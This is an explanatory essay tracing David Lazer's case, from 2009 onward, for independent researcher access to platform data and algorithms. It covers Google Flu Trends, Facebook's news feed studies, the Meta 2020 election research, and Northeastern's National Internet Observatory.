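# David Lazer's case for researcher access to platform data and algorithms

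## The articles of 2009 to 2015: private data and hidden algorithms

David Lazer is a political scientist and computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He taught at the Harvard Kennedy School from 1998 to 2009, according to his Northeastern faculty profile, *David Lazer*. His field, computational social science, uses computational methods to study human behaviour in large, complex data sets. Since 2009 he has argued, mostly with co-authors, that research on society should not depend on data that private companies hold and may withdraw. Three short articles in *Science*, published in 2009, 2014 and 2015, set out the early form of this argument. The call for laws that would require companies to open their data came later.

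When a commuter likes a friend's photograph on Facebook, the company's servers record the like, the time and the friend. Social scientists use the term digital trace data for such records, which people leave behind when they use phones, websites and apps. If the commuter installs an app that maps her friendships, the app has to get the data through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets outside programs request data from a company's service. The Oxford researcher Bernie Hogan (2018), in *Social Media Giveth, Social Media Taketh Away*, likens an API to an electrical socket, which delivers power in the same form to a toaster or a television. But the company controls the API and can change what data it supplies. A researcher at an American university who wants to use the commuter's records in a study of friendship will also usually need approval from her institutional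 review board (IRB), the committee that reviews studies involving people. Facebook's own researchers can get the data without the API, and their studies go through the company's internal review.

### The 2009 article

For most of the history of social science, researchers could study how people interact only by asking them, usually once and often only a few dozen at a time. In February 2009, Lazer and fourteen co-authors contrasted this in *Science* with the digital records that now accumulate without anyone asking questions. Researchers might use a firm's internal e-mail to study which communication habits go with high performance, phone locations to study how influenza spreads, and blogs and web searches to study how a rumour travels during an election campaign.

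Lazer had already described two such studies in *Life in the network*, a talk from the previous December (Lazer, 2008). One used call records from about 7 million customers of a European mobile phone company. In the other, smaller study, he and two colleagues logged the calls, locations and physical proximity of about 100 students for nine months, and asked them who their friends were and how often they met. Pairs of non-friends who had not been near each other reported this correctly 99.5% of the time, but pairs of friends did so only 35% of the time. Researchers could therefore use phone data to correct survey answers, at least on a matter as simple as who had been near whom. From the phone data alone, they could also distinguish mutual friends from mutual non-friends with about 95% accuracy.

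Lazer and his co-authors pointed out that computational social science was already happening inside Google, Yahoo and the US National Security Agency, while the leading journals of economics, sociology and political science showed little sign of it. They worried that companies and government agencies might keep the field to themselves, or that a privileged group of academics might get access to private data and publish papers that nobody else could criticise or replicate. Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2009) called this second outcome the "Dead Sea Scrolls" model in their manuscript, *Life in the network*, after the ancient texts that a small circle of scholars kept largely to themselves for decades. The printed version drops the name. Lazer had first-hand experience of such an arrangement, since his own study of call records relied on a phone company's data.

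Simply publishing the data was not a safe solution, as the internet company AOL had shown. In 2006 it released some 20 million searches that 650,000 of its users had made over three months, by Time's count, intending to help academic research. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number, and people search for their own towns and relatives. Writers Write's *AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (2006) recounts how *The New York Times* identified 62-year-old Thelma Arnold as user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold. AOL withdrew the data and apologised.

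Finding the person behind a record that carries no name is called re-identification. Lazer and co-authors gave a more troubling case from medicine. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, took several genetic databases offline after researchers found a statistical way to tell whether a given person's DNA was included. The databases held only the overall frequency of genetic markers in a group, with no individual records.

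The fifteen authors worried that one dramatic privacy breach could lead to rules that would stifle the field, so they wanted researchers to regulate themselves first. IRBs would have to learn how re-identification works, because many could not judge the risk in a complex data set. IRBs might also need to oversee a secure, central store, since existing data sets were scattered among research groups that were not equally skilled at protecting them. The authors also wanted researchers to build tools that protect privacy while preserving the information a study needs, and universities and industry to agree on ways of sharing data that would protect customers and shield companies from liability.

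The fear of a single breach was well founded. In 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that an academic had built, and Facebook cut back outside access again. The remedies of 2009 look weaker in hindsight because nearly all of them bind researchers and their universities. A company could have refused to share data, or stopped sharing it, without breaking any rule the authors proposed.

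### Google Flu Trends

Lazer's next article in *Science*, written with Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani and published in March 2014, addressed a problem that remains even when a company is generous. Google Flu Trends was a free service that estimated the level of influenza in the United States from people's Google searches. It tried to match the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC's reports typically arrive about two weeks late, and Google hoped to supply the number immediately.

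To build the tracker, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that fitted best. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms will fit by chance. The engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, for example, which rise and fall with the flu only because both happen in winter. Lazer and his three colleagues called this first version "part flu detector, part winter detector." It completely missed a new strain that spread outside the usual flu season in 2009.

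Google revised the model that year, and it then erred in the other direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They exceeded the CDC's figure by more than half in the 2011–12 season and, Lazer said just before publication, by 130% at the peak of the next winter. Projecting forward from the CDC's own late reports was more accurate, with a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google's tracker. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. The searches therefore did contain information about flu, but extracting it required repeated checks against the CDC's data.

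Lazer and colleagues suspected that the tracker ran high for so long because Google had changed its search engine. Press reports blamed a media panic about flu, but a panic in one season cannot account for two years of errors, and the tracker had worked during earlier scares. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold would now see influenza on the list and search again to find out which of the two they had. The extra searches would raise the tracker's estimate though nobody else had fallen ill. The changes improved Google's search engine but made the tracker less accurate, because it relied on people searching as they had before.

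The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the tracker's errors. But Google had never published the model's 45 search terms, and its public tool for finding such terms did not reproduce the examples it had released. Outsiders could not test the effect of each change to the search engine, or even rerun the original analysis to check the published result, much as Lazer and co-authors had feared in 2009.

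Some readers took the paper as a verdict on big data as a whole. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) replied to three of them in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response*, writing that the tracker's problems were not inherent to the field. That seems right. The narrower lesson is that anyone who measures society through a commercial service needs to know when and how the service changed, and the company may be the only one who can tell them.

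### Facebook's study of its own news feed

In May 2015 *Science* published a study by three Facebook researchers. One of them, Lada Adamic, had co-written the 2009 article while a professor at the University of Michigan. That article's illustration, a map of links among conservative and liberal blogs, comes from her earlier work on blogs that anyone could read. In the 2015 study she again examined how much people see of opposing political views, this time with data that only Facebook had.

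A Facebook user's news feed is a list of friends' posts, ordered by an algorithm. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic examined whether that algorithm confines people to a "filter bubble", where they see only views they already hold. They tracked the news links that circulated from July 2014 to January 2015 among 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles. They used a text classifier to separate "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment. They scored each hard story by the average ideology of the users who shared it, and counted it as cross-cutting if it came from the opposite political side from the user viewing it.

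The researchers could now compare what friends shared (3.8 billion cases), what appeared on the user's screen (903 million) and what the user clicked (59 million). In a plainer account for the public, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, gave the share of cross-cutting stories at each stage:

| Hard news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
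|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the news feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

The big drop comes from people's choice of friends. To isolate the effect of the ranking, the researchers compared a user's chances of seeing cross-cutting and agreeable stories that friends had shared. The chance of seeing a cross-cutting story was 8% lower for liberals and 5% lower for conservatives. After allowing for how high in the feed a story stood, they found that liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on an agreeable one, and conservatives 17% less likely. They concluded that individual choices limit exposure more than algorithms do.

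That conclusion fits the results for conservatives. For liberals, the ranking took away slightly more than clicking did, and choice outweighs the ranking only if it includes the choice of friends, as it did in Lazer's summary of the study. The algorithm decides how high a story appears, and people click less on lower stories, so the ranking may also have caused some of the fall in the last row of the table.

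Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar, went further in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study*. He thought it was a mistake to compare the effect of users' choices with the algorithm's, since users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. Both steps narrow what people see, and a small effect at one does not excuse the other.

Sandvig also objected to the sample, a complaint that newspapers picked up. The study included only adults who logged in at least four days a week, had interacted with at least one hard-news link, and gave a political affiliation that the researchers could interpret. Sandvig worked out from the study's appendix that 9% of users stated their politics and 46% of those did so in usable form, which leaves about 4% of users. People who state their politics probably read political news differently from people who don't, so the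 selection rule probably affected the result. In *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) complained that the journal had given such basic information about the sample so little prominence. On The Society Pages, Nathan Jurgenson warned against the "Big-N trick", by which he meant treating 10.1 million people as a representative sample because the number is large.

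The Facebook researchers replied within weeks, in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015). They said they had deliberately studied users who state their politics, because worries about filter bubbles mostly concern people engaged in politics. They put this group at 25% of active US adults. Sandvig's figure was 4%, largely because he divided by everyone on the site, whereas 25% implies a base of about 40 million frequent visitors. The researchers conceded that men were more likely than women to state their politics (31% against 22%), that heavy users were more likely to do so than lighter ones, and that the data could not support estimates for the whole US public. In a preliminary check, they found that users with weaker political leanings saw and clicked more content from the other side.

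The study's wording also changed. Sandvig, who read it online on 7 May, quoted a claim to "conclusively establish" the finding. The June print edition drops that phrase and begins the sentence with "Within the population under study here", which makes the objection about the sample much weaker. Sandvig's point about the sequence does not depend on the sample, and the reply did not address it.

### Why Lazer wanted independent research

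*Science* printed a commentary by Lazer alongside the study. He was kinder to it than the bloggers were, calling the finding important and praising Facebook for paying for public research on its own product. But he worried about a world in which only Facebook could do such work.

Lazer thought Facebook's researchers would learn little from reading the news feed's code, even if they could walk to the next building to do it. What a feed shows depends on what people's friends post and what people click, and the clicks change the ranking, so the pattern appears only when people use the algorithm. As an example, he cited changes to the feed that Facebook announced on 21 April 2015, after the study's data ended. One was meant to make sure that users saw posts from the friends they cared about. If people's closest friends also tend to share their politics, that change will filter out more opposing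 views, even though it makes no reference to politics. A small effect measured in 2014 might be large a year later, so someone would have to keep measuring it.

Sandvig, by contrast, complained that Facebook was putting research about its algorithm through peer review without disclosing how the algorithm worked. Lazer's argument doesn't fully answer this complaint. Code may be a poor guide to effects, but the flu tracker had shown how badly outsiders can go wrong when they don't know what a company has changed. They need the observations and at least a record of the changes.

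Outside researchers need access to observe a platform, and Lazer stressed that this access can be revoked. He had a recent example from Facebook. Until 30 April 2015, an app with one user's permission could collect data about that user's friends through Facebook's API. Academics used this to map friendships and study who influences whom. Facebook then moved all apps to a new version of the API. In the company's notice to developers, *What to Expect on April 30*, Cross (2015) wrote that the change was meant to give people more control over the information they share with apps. An app could now see only those friends who had installed it themselves, which made it useless for mapping someone's friendships. The Week, in *Your new Facebook privacy is really bumming out presidential campaigns*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the change was "rippling through academia, business and presidential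 politics".

Hogan doubts that privacy was the main motive. He notes that Facebook had described some of the channels it was closing as rarely used, although popular apps relied on them and people had uploaded more than a million friendship networks to a single analysis site. He thinks the company was tightening its control over the record of who knows whom. But the privacy problem was real, because the user who installed an app had agreed to share data and the user's friends had not. Lazer granted that the change benefited privacy, but he objected that a company had sharply cut what outsiders could collect and no one else had a say. That objection holds whatever Facebook's motive was. He feared that soon only Facebook's own researchers would be able to study Facebook, which he called "an unhealthy weighting of the dice of scientific exploration". Other platforms made similar closures in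 2023 and 2024.

Lazer cited a study of online shops that he had co-written the year before as an example of useful research on such systems. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues carried out an algorithm audit, a test from outside that records what an algorithm shows to different users or accounts. They tested whether the shops charged people different prices for the same item, and whether they steered some people towards more expensive items by placing these higher in the search results.

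These practices were hard to separate from noise. Two shoppers may see different prices because stock has changed, or because their requests reached different data centres. Under an IRB protocol, the team paid 300 people a dollar each to run a set of searches on the sites of 10 large retailers and 6 travel companies. Each time a participant searched, a computer sent two more copies of the same search at the same moment, from the same internet address and with no browsing history. Any difference between the two copies had to be noise. If the participant's results differed from a copy's by more than that, the site was tailoring them.

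Nine of the 16 sites showed signs of it. In one case a participant saw a hotel at $633 while both copies of the search returned $565. The team then set up artificial accounts that differed in a single feature, to find out what set off the differences:

- Cheaptickets and Orbitz took an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels for customers who had logged in.
- Travelocity cut about $15 from a similar share of hotels for people using iPhones and iPads.
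- Expedia and Hotels.com sorted visitors at random into three groups and showed some of them more expensive hotels first.
- Home Depot steered people on mobile phones towards more expensive products.

On most sites, fewer than one product in 200 had inconsistent prices. Orbitz confirmed the members' discounts and Expedia confirmed the experiments on its visitors, which is decent evidence that the method works. Expedia denied varying its prices for rental cars but could not explain the team's results. According to Lazer, the study led to public debate and to discussions with European Union regulators. The team did not need the companies' permission, and the companies could not withhold the results.

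Hannak and colleagues acknowledged that an audit like this has limits. It can show that a site tailors its results but not that a site doesn't, because the site may respond to some feature that nobody tested. The findings describe the spring of 2014 and may have stopped being true the next time a site changed its software. The team could not work out why some of its paid participants got different results on several sites at once. A shop is also easier to audit than a news feed, because it shows its prices to anyone who searches. A news feed is made from one person's friends and past clicks, and an artificial account has neither. An outsider with a script could not have counted the 903 million times that a friend's news story appeared on somebody's screen.

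## The 2020 article and the test of working with Meta

By 2020 computational social science had its own conferences and summer schools, and thousands of papers. That August, Lazer and fourteen co-authors returned to *Science* to assess the field in *Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities* (Lazer, Pentland et al., 2020). They thought the field had done well with whatever data companies would give it, but could no longer accept this as its main way of working.

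Researchers could get some platform data through public APIs. They could get other data only by working with a company, often in its offices, or through personal contacts and one-off deals that usually involved a nondisclosure agreement, which limits what they may reveal. *There Aren’t Any Rules on How Social Scientists Use Private Data*, an earlier essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes one such deal. Uber paid social scientists to compare its service with ordinary taxis, and they found Uber cheaper and faster. But the company had kept the right to decide whether to release the results, so nobody can tell whether it would have released the opposite finding.

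Companies had also been cutting back the data outsiders could collect. Lazer and colleagues accepted that companies sometimes had good reasons, such as European privacy law or the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but warned that research that depends on such decisions may be biased as well as unreliable.

Even when a company shares its data generously, it collected them to run a product, and its own ranking has shaped them. Suppose a woman likes sport and politics equally, and clicks on one in ten of the posts she sees about either. Her friends share 100 posts on each. The platform shows her 80 of the sport posts and 20 of the political ones, so its records contain eight clicks on sport and two on politics. A researcher with only the clicks will conclude that she prefers sport by four to one. If the platform changes its ranking and shows her 50 of each, she will click on five of each, and her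 interest in politics will seem to have more than doubled. A researcher who knew what she saw could divide clicks by posts seen and get one in ten in both cases, but APIs rarely supply that information. Real rankings are even harder to correct for, because they favour the posts a person is most likely to click.

Academics can instead buy data from audience-measurement firms such as Comscore and Nielsen. Lazer and his co-authors objected that these firms' methods are sometimes opaque and that most researchers can't afford their data. A published reply, *Computational Social Science: On Measurement*, defended commercial audience data. But even if the data are good, the price limits who can use them to check a finding.

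The authors were just as critical of universities. Few offered proper guidance on handling sensitive data, and IRBs still judged digital trace data inconsistently. Nobody had settled how to handle data that a person shares about herself but that also reveals something about her friends. Social scientists and computer scientists tended to work in different parts of campus, under separate budgets, and promotion committees gave too little credit for joint work.

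### What the authors recommended

Lazer and his co-authors first recommended that researchers work with companies more, on better terms, because they thought corporate data was too important to ignore and too expensive to collect in any other way. They wanted enforceable guidelines on ethics, transparency, replication and researchers' autonomy, and they pointed to the secure centres where economists already analyse government records. These centres decide who gets access, monitor the results researchers take out and enforce the privacy rules.

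They also saw why companies might not follow the government's example. An agency holds data in trust for the public, but a company treats data as an asset, and its shareholders gain little from public scrutiny. They rejected any company veto over what a paper says, but accepted that which questions researchers could study would always be open to negotiation. That is a large concession, because a company that can steer researchers away from a question has less need to censor the answer.

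The COVID-19 pandemic had produced some new partnerships. Twitter, for example, gave approved researchers a live stream of posts about the disease. Lazer and his co-authors wondered whether such arrangements would outlast the emergency. By 2023 Twitter had revoked its special access for academics. *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* (Meyer, Basl and colleagues, 2023), which Lazer co-authored, called the loss disastrous for researchers.

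The 2020 article's second recommendation was that researchers build their own data infrastructures. Large panels of volunteers could contribute data or take part in experiments, and researchers could record how the major platforms' algorithms behave over time. Lazer later helped build one such system, the National Internet Observatory.

In the same passage, the authors called for laws that "allow and mandate" ethical access to data and rigorous auditing of platforms. This was the main change since 2009, when nearly all the proposed remedies were rules for researchers to impose on themselves. Allowing access would protect researchers who collect data without a company's consent, as Lazer's team had done with online shops, while mandating it would make companies hand over data that only they have. The authors did not say which data companies should have to provide, who should qualify to receive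 them or who would enforce the requirement, and legislators later had to work out these details.

They also asked for large investments in research ethics, and asked universities to make joint appointments and reward collaboration. They urged the field to solve practical problems, since nobody would pay for infrastructure on this scale just to get more journal articles.

### The genome project as a model for ethics

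For the ethics work, the authors looked to the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. They said the project had spent more than $300 million on its programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. That total probably includes spending after the project ended. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that the two US agencies in charge had spent about $76 million on ELSI by the end of the 1999 fiscal year.

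The programme began in 1988, when James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. His agency设 aside 3% at first and soon 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. The money paid for research on issues such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers.

The programme's independence was harder to secure than its funding. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had to have some limits. By 1997 the group no longer existed. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) acknowledges that the programme's influence on policy is still disputed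 after 35 years.

The model doesn't fit platforms well. Congress could reserve 5% of the genome budget because taxpayers were paying for the research, but no public budget pays for Facebook's news feed. And if an ethics group struggled to stay independent of a public agency, staying independent of a company would probably be no easier.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and one of the fifteen authors, has since proposed the same model for artificial intelligence in a 2025 column in *Science*. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) lists her four principles as integrating ethics into research, funding it steadily, involving communities and gathering rigorous evidence. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, a podcast conversation, Nelson and Green (2026) discussed what the genome programme had achieved. Nelson gave the example of the Chinese researcher who edited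 human genes. She said that years of ethical debate had not stopped him but had allowed scientists around the world to condemn the experiment almost at once. She contrasted this with the arguments over who is to blame when a young person dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

That claim is modest and plausible. Making Science Public expresses doubt that the model will transfer easily, because private companies control AI, develop it fast and make the most important choices through mathematics that few outsiders can follow. Communities mostly get a say in how people use a system, while industry experts control its core design.

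### Social Science One

Two of the fifteen authors already knew how hard it was to get data out of Facebook. Gary King of Harvard had founded Social Science One with the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily. The nonprofit was meant to vet academics' requests and give them data on the links that people share on Facebook. According to Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook’s Role In Political Discourse*, charities put up $11 million for the research, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress about the plan. The other author, Nelson, was president of the Social Science Research Council, which managed the grants.

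In a post quoted in Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020), King and Persily admitted that work they had expected to take two months took 20. In August 2019, Nelson (2019) announced in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the funders recommended winding down the project unless Facebook delivered the full data by 30 September. The council would pay existing researchers their full grants regardless.

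Facebook missed the deadline. In December the European advisers of Social Science One complained publicly that scholars had received only a "light" version of the data, with very little scientific value. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, attributed the delay to "technical and legal complexities" and joined the others in ending its support for the grants.

The data finally arrived in February 2020. King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* describes a summary of 38 million web addresses, each shared publicly by users more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Researchers could see figures on who had viewed, shared or liked each address, broken down by age, gender, location and political leaning.

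In the *Science* article that August, Lazer and his co-authors wrote only that the project had "faced challenges in providing data", which understates the problem. Social Science One had money, well-connected founders and a public promise from Facebook, and it still delivered so late that its funders had left. If the legal obstacles were as serious as Hewlett thought, goodwill could not have removed them. That supports the "allow" half of the article's demand as well as the "mandate" half.

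### The studies of the 2020 election

Days after the *Science* article appeared, Facebook (2020) announced a much more ambitious collaboration, on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. Participants would give explicit consent. The researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access form and later release data with the names removed. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

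Two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, led the outside team. They chose 15 others, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). These included Lazer and two more of the 2020 article's fifteen authors, Deen Freelon and Sandra González-Bailón. The project tested the advice Lazer had just given, and he is a co-author of several of its papers. One of them, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment in which people deactivated their accounts.

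The terms were better than those of most earlier deals. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* sets out Meta's formal powers. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin whom Facebook had invited to observe the project, described how things worked in practice when Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him. Between them, the two accounts give this division of control:

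| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Questions and study designs | The academics, but Meta could refuse on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Users' raw data | Meta; the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| Interpretation and wording | The academic lead authors |
| Funding | Meta paid for the study; the academics took no money from it |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |

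Wagner watched 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and he thought the academics could not have done them any other way. But he did not consider the project a model for the future, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims instead that the academics had full independence throughout.

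Wagner's details support his description. Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would allow only simpler changes, such as showing posts in chronological order. Meta also refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a form of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Outsiders can't ask precise questions about data they don't know exist, and former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer such questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

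Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the experimental papers first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There was an innocent reason to start with them, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the first headlines largely favoured Meta. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the results as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and pointed out that no serious researcher blamed social media alone.

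### The experiment with the news feed

Lazer co-authored the best-known of these papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the team gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while the other participants kept the normal algorithm. If the algorithm was changing people's politics, the two groups' politics should have diverged.

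People with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, the share of which was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. This made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that removing political ads from people's feeds for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout among 25,925 Instagram users and a further group on Facebook. But people's minds are hard to change in the last six weeks of a bitter campaign, and Wagner made much the same point about the feed experiments.

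In September 2024 *Science* published a letter that challenged the feed study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" measures, as the company called them, altered the normal feed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their baseline, and the 2023 paper did not report them.

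Bagchi's team found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and the following March. The algorithmic feed had about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, it would have had about 78 without a 24% cut, which would shrink the algorithm's advantage from 41% to 22%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period covered only a little over half of the experiment. On these numbers, the normal algorithm still does better than the chronological feed, but by much less than readers of the 2023 paper would think.

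*Science* published the letter with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors had accepted that Meta's emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is fair, but they described the ranking as if it were fixed, and a reader could not have inferred that Meta had changed it partway through.

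The random assignment is still valid, so the experiment remains a sound comparison of two feeds in autumn 2020. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times, including its effect on attitudes. Google Flu Trends had failed in a similar way, after Google changed its service and researchers misread the results. In the Facebook experiment, though, academics had worked alongside Meta's staff for three years.

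The critics made their case with the Facebook links data, which Social Science One had taken 20 months to obtain. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company had no part in their study. The late and much-criticised dataset therefore let outsiders check Meta's flagship collaboration. The ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023) announced that a University of Michigan archive was also releasing data from the election project. Those data help others check the analysis, but the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

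### Experiments without the company

Researchers have since run feed experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people as they browsed, for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then changed how prominent those posts were. This altered how participants felt about their political opponents. Meta had not let its academic partners design new feeds like this one.

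A larger study in *Nature*, with nearly 5,000 users, found that switching on X's algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the effect lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. The researchers had suspected that an algorithm has a lasting effect on its users, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). If they are right, the Meta experiment could have missed an effect, because it switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. But X in the 2020s is a different service from Facebook in 2020, so both results may be correct.

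Lazer had a higher opinion of the election project than Wagner did. In 2023 he, Meyer and colleagues called it "one powerful model" for studying the internet, but noted that no company, including Meta, had committed to doing anything similar again. When Bagchi and colleagues published their criticism, Facebook had not updated the links data since 2022.

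## The National Internet Observatory: collecting data from users

In 2023 Twitter ended academics' special API access, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Quintana Mathé calls the closures a "rolling disaster" in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, a slide talk from Lazer's lab with figures up to autumn 2024. Meta had also stopped sharing its links data, and academics could no longer afford a 10% sample of all tweets.

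Quintana Mathé doubted that researchers had been studying the right things. The three leading US political science journals drew on Twitter more than any other platform for data. But when Lazer's group surveyed more than 25,000 people, most of their social media time was spent elsewhere, and most of them posted little or nothing. Researchers with an archive of tweets can therefore see what a talkative minority wrote, but not what everyone else read.

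Meyer and colleagues, including Lazer, had proposed an alternative in July 2023. Only a platform and its user have access to what the user was shown, so researchers must get the record from one or the other. Platform-sourced data come from the company, which can stop supplying them, while user-sourced data come from people who agree to share what appears on their screens. Lazer's team had collected user-sourced data for its 2014 study of online shops, but like most such collections, it served one group of researchers. Meyer's group now wanted the shared infrastructure that the 2020 article had called for, covering many platforms and linked to surveys. They compared it to the Hubble telescope and to CERN, the particle physics laboratory, but acknowledged that it would be smaller than a platform's own records and that the people who joined might differ from the public in ways that are hard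 to correct.

### From a user's screen to a researcher's desk

In 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much academic research, awarded Northeastern $15.7 million to build the system, as Northeastern Global News (2021) reported. Lazer leads the resulting National Internet Observatory with Northeastern computer scientists Christo Wilson and David Choffnes. Its browser extension went into use in November 2022.

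A participant typically arrives through an online advertisement. She installs the extension on her computer or an app on her phone, then completes a consent form that puts one main idea on each screen. The form includes seven comprehension questions. One asks whether it is true that, despite the precautions, nobody can guarantee she is completely unidentifiable. She must get at least five right to enrol, and if she doesn't, she has to answer the same seven again. The test isn't hard, because the form gives the right answer after each question. But it goes further than US rules, which require researchers to disclose risks but not to check that anyone has understood them.

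The extension works in Chrome, Edge and three smaller browsers. According to the National Internet Observatory, it can log which sites participants visit, which tab is open and whether they are using the browser. On selected sites, including Google, YouTube, Amazon and ChatGPT, it can also copy the page as it appeared to them. The phone software records which apps they open and for how long, along with network traffic. Participants can browse privately in an incognito window, which the extension does not record. This is a useful protection, but it probably leaves the data thinnest on whatever people most want to hide.

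She can take a 15-minute survey every other month for $3 and a shorter one every week or two for $1. The surveys cover subjects such as politics and mental health, so researchers can connect what people do online with how they feel or vote. One project examines whether people with more depressive symptoms use social media differently.

Participants' data stay in a secure enclave, a controlled computer system at Northeastern where outside researchers run their own code but never receive the records. To get access, researchers take ethics training, sign a code of conduct and explain on a form why they need the data they want. Their university must also sign an agreement that forbids trying to identify participants.

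Staff check every graph or table before it leaves the enclave. Each result must draw on data from at least 30 people, and researchers must explain how any groups overlap. Without the rule on overlaps, someone could publish the total hours that 31 people spent on a website, and then the total for 30 of the same people. Any reader could subtract one total from the other to find how many hours the remaining person spent there.

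### Where the research rules stop

US law requires much less than this. The main regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, has its origins in the 1970s, when its drafters were thinking of medical and behavioural experiments. It covers federally funded researchers who interact with people or obtain identifiable private information about them. Recruiting the panel clearly falls under the rule, and Northeastern's IRB reviewed the project.

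But if the team removes the names and puts the records in a repository, a researcher elsewhere can use them without ever dealing with the participants. The rule treats data as identifiable only if that researcher can readily work out who someone is. Legally, the study then has no research subjects, and no IRB has to review it. The searches AOL released in 2006 had no names attached either. The Observatory also gives each participant a number, but its team tells participants that this does not make them anonymous, because anyone who searches for their own name puts it in the data.

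The danger can also grow after the data are collected. Meyer and colleagues gave the example of searches about how to end a pregnancy, which carried little legal risk in the United States until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Soon afterwards, they wrote, some states made it a crime to share information online about how to obtain an abortion. A participant who had agreed to the study before then could not have weighed that risk.

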